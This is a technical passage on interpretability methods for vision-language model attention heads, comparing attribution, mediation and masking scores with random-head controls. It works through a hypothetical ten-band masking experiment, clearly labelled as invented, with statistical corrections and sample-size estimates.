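Cutting off 75% of the heads helps reveal redundant ones. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. The answer always survives when the first head is intact, but when that head is cut off, the answer survives only if the second is intact, which happens 25% of the time. The first head's coefficient is therefore 0.75. Cutting off only 12.5% of the heads would give a coefficient of $1 - 0.875 = 0.125$, and both heads would look unimportant. The disadvantage of cutting off so many is that the model is in an unusual state throughout the experiment, with most of its heads unable to use the image.

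The coefficients showed no significant correlation with visual attention mass in any of the ten models, and preserving the answer took more heads when they were selected by attention than by coefficient. In the LLaVA models, many early heads had high visual attention mass but little effect, while the important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. Bi and colleagues found that removing heads did the most damage in the early layers, but they removed whole heads, whereas head attribution blocks only the flow from image to text.

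For three example pictures, Kim and colleagues list the five most important heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Head 29 of layer 14 is on all three lists, but head 24 of the same layer, which ranks first among the localisation heads selected by attention, is on none. The two methods can therefore select different heads, though three pictures are too few to estimate the overlap, and naming an object is a different task from finding one.

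Schaumlöffel and colleagues used causal mediation, which here means activation patching applied to one head at a time. They removed an object from each of 50 photographs, filled in the background and inserted the head's activations from the original picture into a run on the edited one, at all positions in the prompt. With $P$ as the perplexity of the correct answer (lower when the model finds the answer more likely), the mediation fraction is

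$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{edited}} - P_{\text{original}}} .$$

If the perplexity is 2 on the original picture, 10 on the edited one and 6 after the insertion, the head has closed half the gap. On a logarithmic scale it has closed only about a third, so the fractions depend on the scale.

Most heads had fractions near zero. In LLaVA-1.5, the heads with clear effects were mainly in layers 11 to 16, both for locating an object and for recognising that it was present. Most of these heads therefore come before the layers that Xi and colleagues altered in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

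The two tasks relied on partly different heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the top 50 heads for each task had 20 in common, compared with two or three expected by chance. The paper concludes that the pathways have little redundancy, but inserting one head at a time can't establish this, because two redundant heads could each restore the answer. The paper doesn't compare its heads with an attention ranking, so their overlap is unknown, although they are in similar layers to the best localisation heads.

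The methods differ greatly in cost. The table gives the approximate number of runs for one image and one short answer in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Score | Runs | Main assumption |
|---|---:|---|
| Visual attention mass | 1 | Attention indicates use |
| Gradient estimate | 1, plus a gradient | A small change predicts the effect of complete removal |
| Causal mediation | 1,026 | The edited picture differs only in the object |
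| Head attribution | 10,000 | The heads' contributions add up |

Head attribution takes about 0.81 GPU-hours per image, or roughly 160 for 200 images. The gradient estimate of Cheng and colleagues slightly more than doubles the time per generated token. To check the estimate, they switched off the image part of 32 heads for each of 50 questions. The estimate had the right sign in 93.1% of cases, and its correlation with the measured effect was 0.90, though only 0.78 for randomly chosen heads.

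That accuracy applies to the position where the model produces its answer. The method reuses the prompt's stored keys and values, so it misses the contribution of a head that brought the kettle's colour to an earlier text token. Extending the gradient to the whole prompt would include such heads, and for LLaVA-1.5-7B it would still need far fewer runs than testing all 1,024 heads one at a time.

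## Controls, and a band experiment worked through

Ranking heads by their effect takes many runs, so most researchers still rank them by attention and then test a selected group. That test requires a comparison with other heads. Kadir and Sonntag compared twelve groups of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B with hundreds of random groups. They also compared one of the twelve with groups they had built to disrupt the model in general.

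### Measuring necessity

Kadir and Sonntag formed the twelve groups by taking the 100 heads, out of 1,152, with the most attention to the relevant panel under each of the twelve scores described earlier. The scores cover every combination of two kinds of question, three attention sources and two collections of images. These options come from the gaze-head and retrieval-head studies, so the twelve scores include the ones those studies used.

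They tested the groups on ImageNet photographs, which they had not used to select heads. The model receives one photograph, the question "Which of the following is shown in this image?" and four options. It doesn't write an answer. The researchers take the probabilities of the four letters from a single forward pass and rescale them to add up to one. They then mask all the visual tokens from the 100 heads and record how far the probability of the correct letter $c$ falls. They do the same with an unrelated photograph that shows none of the four options. The Necessity Contrast Score is the difference between the two falls:

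$$\text{NCS}(S) = \bigl[P(c \mid x^{+}) - P_S(c \mid x^{+})\bigr] - \bigl[P(c \mid x^{-}) - P_S(c \mid x^{-})\bigr].$$

Here $x^{+}$ is the photograph that shows the correct option, $x^{-}$ is the unrelated one, and $P_S$ is the probability when the heads in $S$ have no access to the image.

Subtracting the second bracket is meant to cancel generic damage, but it can't do this well because the model gives $c$ a probability of only 0.217 with an unrelated photograph. That is about what guessing would give, so damage can't lower it much. In practice the second bracket averages close to zero, and the score is essentially the fall in the first.

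The table gives the scores of the twelve groups.

| Questions used to select heads | Attention source | Comics | Photographs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Numbered panel | Last prompt token | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Numbered panel | Answer tokens | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| Numbered panel | Question tokens | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Named object | Last prompt token | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| Named object | Answer tokens | 0.030 | 0.010 |
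| Named object | Question tokens | 0.116 | 0.126 |

Heads selected at the question tokens scored 0.083 higher on average than heads selected at the last token, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance ($p = 6 \times 10^{-10}$). The gaze-head score, which uses numbered panels and the last prompt token, selected heads that could be perturbed without measurably affecting performance on this task.

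Even the largest effect is modest. Masking the image from the best group of heads, while the other 1,052 heads still have access to it, lowers the probability of the correct letter from 0.995 to about 0.88. Without any image the probability would be about 0.25, so this drop is roughly 15% of the possible drop.

### Random heads and generic damage

For each group, Kadir and Sonntag drew 20 sets of layer-matched random heads, leaving out the heads in the group itself. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the group, its p-value is

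$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

With 20 random sets, $p$ cannot fall below $1/21 \approx 0.048$, which is too high to be significant after correcting for twelve comparisons. The researchers therefore drew 250 sets for the two groups selected with named objects and question tokens. Both groups scored above all 250. The random sets averaged 0.002 and −0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.007. Each group's corrected p-value is $12/251 \approx 0.048$, the lowest that 250 draws allow. The other two question-token groups also scored above all 20 of their random sets, and more draws might have made them significant too.

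A second kind of random set also matches image attention, by replacing each selected head with one from the same layer and the same fifth of the image-attention distribution. All four question-token groups still scored above all 20 of these sets, and no last-token group did. The effect therefore doesn't come from depth or the amount of attention to the image.

To test for generic damage, the researchers used five more sets of heads and added questions that the model can answer from the text alone, each paired with an irrelevant photograph. The table shows how much the probability of the correct letter fell.

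| Heads masked | Image questions, image masked | Text questions, text masked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Selected group (100) | 0.112 | 0.645 |
| Most attention to the first token (100) | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Most attention to text (100) | 0.002 | 0.415 |
| Three whole layers (96) | 0.005 | 0.232 |
| Random heads (200) | 0.006 | 0.718 |
| Random heads (400) | 0.010 | 0.776 |

Masking the image from the selected group changed the answer probability on text questions by less than 0.00001. Masking the text from the same heads lowered it by 0.645, so damage to these heads can show up on text questions. Together, these results are good evidence that the group's drop on image questions comes from missing visual information.

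Some of the five comparison sets are weak controls, because heads that attend mainly to text or to the first token have little image attention to lose, and masking the image from them changes little. The 100 heads that attend most to the image as a whole are a harder test, because masking removes far more of their attention. They scored −0.002, no higher than random heads ($p = 0.71$).

Kadir and Sonntag also built a test in which generic damage cancels within each question. The model sees a grid of four photographs, only one of which matches an answer option. The researchers hide either the matching photograph or another one from the selected heads:

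$$\text{NCS}_{\text{grid}}(S) = P(c \mid \text{other photograph hidden}) - P(c \mid \text{matching photograph hidden}).$$

Both edits mask the same number of tokens, so damage from masking itself should affect both terms. Replacing the photographs with grey squares for all heads gives a difference of 0.716, the largest attainable. On 120 grids, the eight groups selected at question or answer tokens scored between 0.181 and 0.381, or 25% to 53% of that maximum. The four last-token groups scored at most 0.007.

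### Where the heads need the image

A head can attend to the image from many positions, and the researchers masked these positions separately. The results below are for the group selected with photographs, named objects and question tokens.

| Positions that lose access to the image | Necessity score |
|---|---:|
| All | 0.126 |
| Image positions | −0.001 |
| Question and options | 0.140 |
| Last position | 0.000 |

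The whole effect arises at the question and option tokens. By the last position, the model no longer needs these heads to carry information from the photograph, because the text tokens already contain it. This matches the indirect route found in LLaVA models. Groups selected for their attention from the last position also had no effect there, with scores of −0.001 and −0.003.

These scores concern only access to the image. The mask leaves text attention intact, so the same heads may still matter at the last position for copying information from the text.

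### Steering random heads

The second score measures steerability. The model sees a grid of four photographs and a question with four options, one for each photograph. The researchers steer a group of heads to the correct photograph $r_c$, then to a wrong one $r_d$, and compare the probability of the correct letter:

$$\text{CERS}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(c \mid S \to r_c) - P(c \mid S \to r_d)\bigr].$$

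The name stands for Contrastive Evidence-Region Steering. A score of zero means it makes no difference where the heads attend, and a negative score means that steering them to the correct photograph makes the correct answer less likely.

At the strength used in the gaze-head study, the twelve groups scored between −0.303 and 0.173. Individual layer-matched random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, and no group differed significantly from its own random sets (the lowest $p$ was 0.14). The group with the highest necessity score had a steering score of 0.148, while its random sets averaged 0.147. The amount of image attention didn't predict how well a random set steered.

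Kadir and Sonntag therefore object to the controls in two earlier studies. Gandikota and Bau compared their gaze heads with a single random set of 100 heads, and Park and colleagues compared their visual retrieval heads with a single random set of 20. When random sets vary this much, comparing a selected set with only one of them can't show where it falls in their range.

The objection is much stronger for steering than for masking. The necessity scores of random sets hardly vary, so one draw is fairly representative. Park and colleagues also found little effect from removing random heads in eleven models, which makes a lucky draw unlikely. A bigger weakness is that they didn't match the random heads by layer.

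In Gandikota and Bau's steering experiments, the success rate of random heads ranged from 0% to 31% across ten models, which fits the claim that single draws are unreliable. But the gaze heads did better than the random heads in all ten. Kadir and Sonntag tested the gaze-head score on eight other models and a wider set of tasks. The heads it selected had a higher steering score than one random set in every model, although in one the margin was only 0.003. If selected and random heads were equally steerable, this would happen by chance once in $2^8 = 256$ times. The lack of a difference in Qwen3-VL-8B may therefore be particular to that model, the photograph grids or the strength of the steering.

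The strength of the edit is a plausible explanation. The default edit forces all of a head's attention onto the target region. A gentler edit adds 3 to the region's scores and subtracts 3 from those of the rest of the image, which multiplies the region's weight relative to the text by $e^3 \approx 20$. Suppose a selected head gives 17% of its attention to the image, a random head gives 5%, and a quarter of each share falls on the target. The gentler edit raises the target's share of the head's total attention to 51% in the selected head but only 21% in the random one.

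In a small pilot at this strength, the two groups with the highest necessity scores had steering scores of 0.869 and 0.789. Each group scored higher than all five of its random sets, which averaged −0.103 and 0.204 respectively. Five sets per group are too few to establish a difference, because $p$ can't fall below $1/6$. The random sets also weren't matched for image attention, and my example above suggests that this could produce much of the gap.

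Image attention can't be the whole explanation, though, because two groups of heads selected with the gaze-head score had similar image attention but scored 0.308 and 0.027.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next*, the follow-up to the gaze-head study, doesn't cite Kadir and Sonntag, but two of its results bear on the dispute. Its 32 gaze heads, selected by causal effect, sit at the end of a chain that finds the panel with a named shape and reads the letter inside it. The researchers gave these heads the queries the heads had computed for a different question, rather than forcing their attention. The model then answered with the letter in the other panel in 74.0% of cases, compared with 0.0% for random heads from the same layers. Random heads therefore do not steer the model when the edit is realistic. In the second result, described earlier, most answers survived when the gaze heads lost access to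 the image, but almost none survived when the text in between lost access too. A necessity score of zero can therefore mean that the model has a second route to the same information.

### Consequences for percentile bands

Xi and colleagues rank heads by their attention from the last position. Kadir and Sonntag's closest equivalent is the set of heads with the most attention to the whole image, also measured at the last prompt token. That set's score of −0.002 suggests that the band of heads ranked as most visual could be cut off from the image without harm, even in a model that depends on other heads' access to it.

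That set shares more than a third of its heads with each of the question-token groups. So masking the image from a large part of a necessary group can have no measurable effect, presumably because the remaining heads supply the same information. If a cut splits such a group between two bands, both bands could look unnecessary. A band can also look unnecessary just because it is too small. The researchers found no loss when they masked random subsets of 9 to 29 of the heads that two question-token groups share, but they did find a loss when they masked all the shared heads.

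Ranking heads within each layer, as Xi and colleagues do, also weakens the signal. When Kadir and Sonntag masked the top three heads of every layer instead of the top 100 in the model, the highest necessity score on photographs fell from 0.126 to 0.046, even though they masked slightly more heads.

The comparison is limited because the two papers have no model in common and the attention source matters less in some models than in others. In Qwen3.5-9B, a last-token group scored 0.223, about the same as the question-token and answer-token groups (0.217 to 0.231). In Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the two last-token groups had a small but detectable effect. The comparison is also limited because all the selected groups, except the set with the most image attention, come from scores for attention to a known region, which Xi and colleagues do not measure.

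The ImageNet task is also so easy that it may hide weak dependence on the last-token heads. A model that gives the correct letter a probability of 0.995 can lose a good deal of evidence before that probability changes. The task probably doesn't hide much, because on eight benchmarks, seven of them harder than ImageNet, the last-token groups of four other models scored at most 0.024, while the other groups scored between 0.071 and 0.402. The results also describe about 9% of the heads at once. Masking only the top 20 gave scores of 0.036 and 0.015, which are too small to support strong conclusions about individual heads.

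### A ten-band experiment

A band experiment can include most of these controls with moderate effort. All results and model details in the example below are invented.

The model has 40 layers of 40 heads. The experimenter runs it on 1,000 questions reserved for ranking, averages each head's visual attention mass over the question tokens, and sorts the heads within each layer. Each of the ten equal bands contains four heads from every layer, for a total of 160. Band 0.9–1.0 contains the heads with the highest visual mass in each layer. The experimenter reports the average visual mass of every band so that readers can check the order, and then keeps the ranking fixed. A second ranking, taken at the last prompt token, would show whether the attention source matters in this model.

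The test uses two kinds of question, both with four options. Image-dependent questions require the photograph, and the model's accuracy on them should fall to about 25% when a blank image replaces it. Text-solvable questions come with an unrelated photograph and a paragraph that contains the answer. The intact model gets about 80% of each kind right, so both scores have the same room to fall.

The questions are worth checking before use. Kadir and Sonntag found that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 85.0% with a grey image and 82.5% with the real one on one task built from MathVista. In their version of CV-Bench, the correct answer was "1" for about 80% of the questions.

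For each band, the experimenter runs the model twice. The first run removes the band's access to the image by setting its attention weights on visual tokens to zero at every position after the image. The second run does the same for text tokens, but leaves the weights on the first token unchanged. Both runs zero the weights after the softmax so that the lost attention doesn't move to other tokens.

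Like each of the ten bands, every random set contains four heads from each layer, so the same 499 random sets can serve as controls for every band. Kadir and Sonntag recommend matching random heads on image attention as well, but that would defeat the purpose here. The bands differ in image attention, so a matched head from the same layer would usually come from the same band.

The experimenter should draw the random sets from all the heads, including those in the band under test. Suppose a single head causes the whole effect. A band chosen at random has a 10% chance of containing that head. When it does, controls that exclude the band's heads cannot contain it, so the band scores above every control and looks highly significant. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% would then give a false positive 10% of the time. Kadir and Sonntag exclude the selected heads from their controls, but a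 single head is unlikely to explain their results, because it would have appeared in some of the small subsets that had no effect.

The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points for four of the ten bands.

| Heads perturbed | Image masked: image questions | Image masked: text questions | Text masked: image questions | Text masked: text questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Band 0.0–0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
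| Band 0.4–0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Band 0.8–0.9 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Band 0.9–1.0 | 12.4 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Random sets (average) | 2.4 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

### The specific effect of a band

Let $L_I(B)$ and $L_T(B)$ be the losses on image-dependent and text-solvable questions when band $B$ has no access to the image. The band's specific effect is

$$E(B) = L_I(B) - L_T(B).$$

Each loss is already a difference between the intact and the perturbed model, so $E$ is a difference of differences. For the most visual band it is $12.4 - 0.6 = 11.8$ points. Masking the image from random heads also has a specific effect, because some of them use the image, and it averages $2.4 - 0.3 = 2.1$ points. The band's excess over random heads is therefore

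$$11.8 - 2.1 = 9.7 \text{ points}.$$

The lowest band has a specific effect of only 0.1 points. Masking text from these heads lowers scores by 9 points or more on both kinds of question, so they matter for language. An experimenter who zeroed the heads' whole output and tested only image-dependent questions could mistake this drop for a loss of visual information.

The random sets also provide a check for redundancy. On average they draw equally from all ten bands, so if heads acted independently, the average effect of the random sets would match the average effect of the ten bands. A clearly larger effect in the random sets would suggest that heads in different bands compensate for each other.

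### Correcting for ten comparisons

If none of the ten bands differed from random heads and the experimenter tested each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$. The Holm correction deals with this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 10, the next by 9, and so on.

None of the 499 random sets has a specific effect as large as the most visual band's, so that band's p-value is $1/500 = 0.002$, or 0.02 after correction. For band 0.8–0.9, the specific effect is 4.0 points, and 14 random sets do at least as well. Its p-value is $15/500 = 0.03$, which looks significant alone but becomes $9 \times 0.03 = 0.27$ after correction, so the experiment gives no firm evidence about this band.

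The correction also sets a minimum number of random sets. The smallest possible corrected p-value is $10/(R+1)$, so getting below 0.05 requires at least 200 sets. With 20 sets, no band could pass, however large its effect.

### How many questions

Suppose that masking the image changes whether the answer is correct for a fraction $d_I$ of image-dependent questions and $d_T$ of text-solvable ones. With $n$ questions of each kind, the standard error of a small specific effect is about $\sqrt{(d_I + d_T)/n}$. To detect an effect of size $\Delta$ with 90% probability at the strictest corrected threshold, $0.05/10 = 0.005$, the experimenter needs

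$$n \approx \frac{(2.81 + 1.28)^2\,(d_I + d_T)}{\Delta^2}.$$

The two numbers in the bracket are the normal quantiles for the threshold and the desired probability. If $d_I = 0.10$ and $d_T = 0.05$, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 1,000 questions of each kind, a 3-point effect about 2,800, and a 1-point effect about 25,000. Detecting gains and losses of less than a point, such as several that Xi and colleagues report, would take a far larger benchmark than VMC-Bench. Recording the probability of the correct letter instead of right and wrong answers can reduce the number of questions needed.

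If some random sets contain important heads by chance, the effects of perturbing random sets will stay spread out no matter how many questions are used. A band's effect has to exceed that spread too.

With 2,800 questions of each kind, ten bands, 499 random sets and two masks, the experiment takes about 5.7 million forward passes. At 20 passes per second, that is about 79 hours on one GPU. Nearly all of the passes are for the random sets.

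### Which pattern supports which claim

The table lists the main possible results. "Falls" means a loss clearly larger than in the random sets.

| Result for a band | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Image masked: accuracy falls on image questions only | The model needs these heads' access to the image |
| Image masked: accuracy falls equally on both kinds | Masking causes generic damage |
| Text masked: accuracy falls equally on both kinds | The heads process language that both kinds require |
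| Text masked: accuracy falls more on image questions | The heads may pass on image information that has reached the text |
| Image masked: image questions suffer as much as in random sets | The ranking doesn't single out the heads that matter |
| No band has an effect alone, but several together do | Heads in different bands back each other up |
| Noise over the image tokens has no effect, but masking them does | The model needs a summary of the image from these heads, not their choice of patches |
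| Gentle steering changes answers, but masking doesn't | The heads can influence the answer, but the model has another route |

The fourth result is easy to overlook because the heads responsible may rank low for visual attention. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* found 16 such heads, called relay heads, which carry the location of the correct panel from the name of the shape to the position where the model answers. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the text, the model kept only 7.8% of its answers, compared with 99.8% when they did the same to random heads from the same layers. Masking only the image from a band would miss such heads.

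If a band shows no effect, the experimenter should report a confidence interval. With 2,800 questions of each kind and the fractions assumed above, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so an excess of 0.3 points would have a 95% interval from about −1.1 to 1.7. This interval rules out a large specific effect, but not a small one or a large contribution that other heads can replace.
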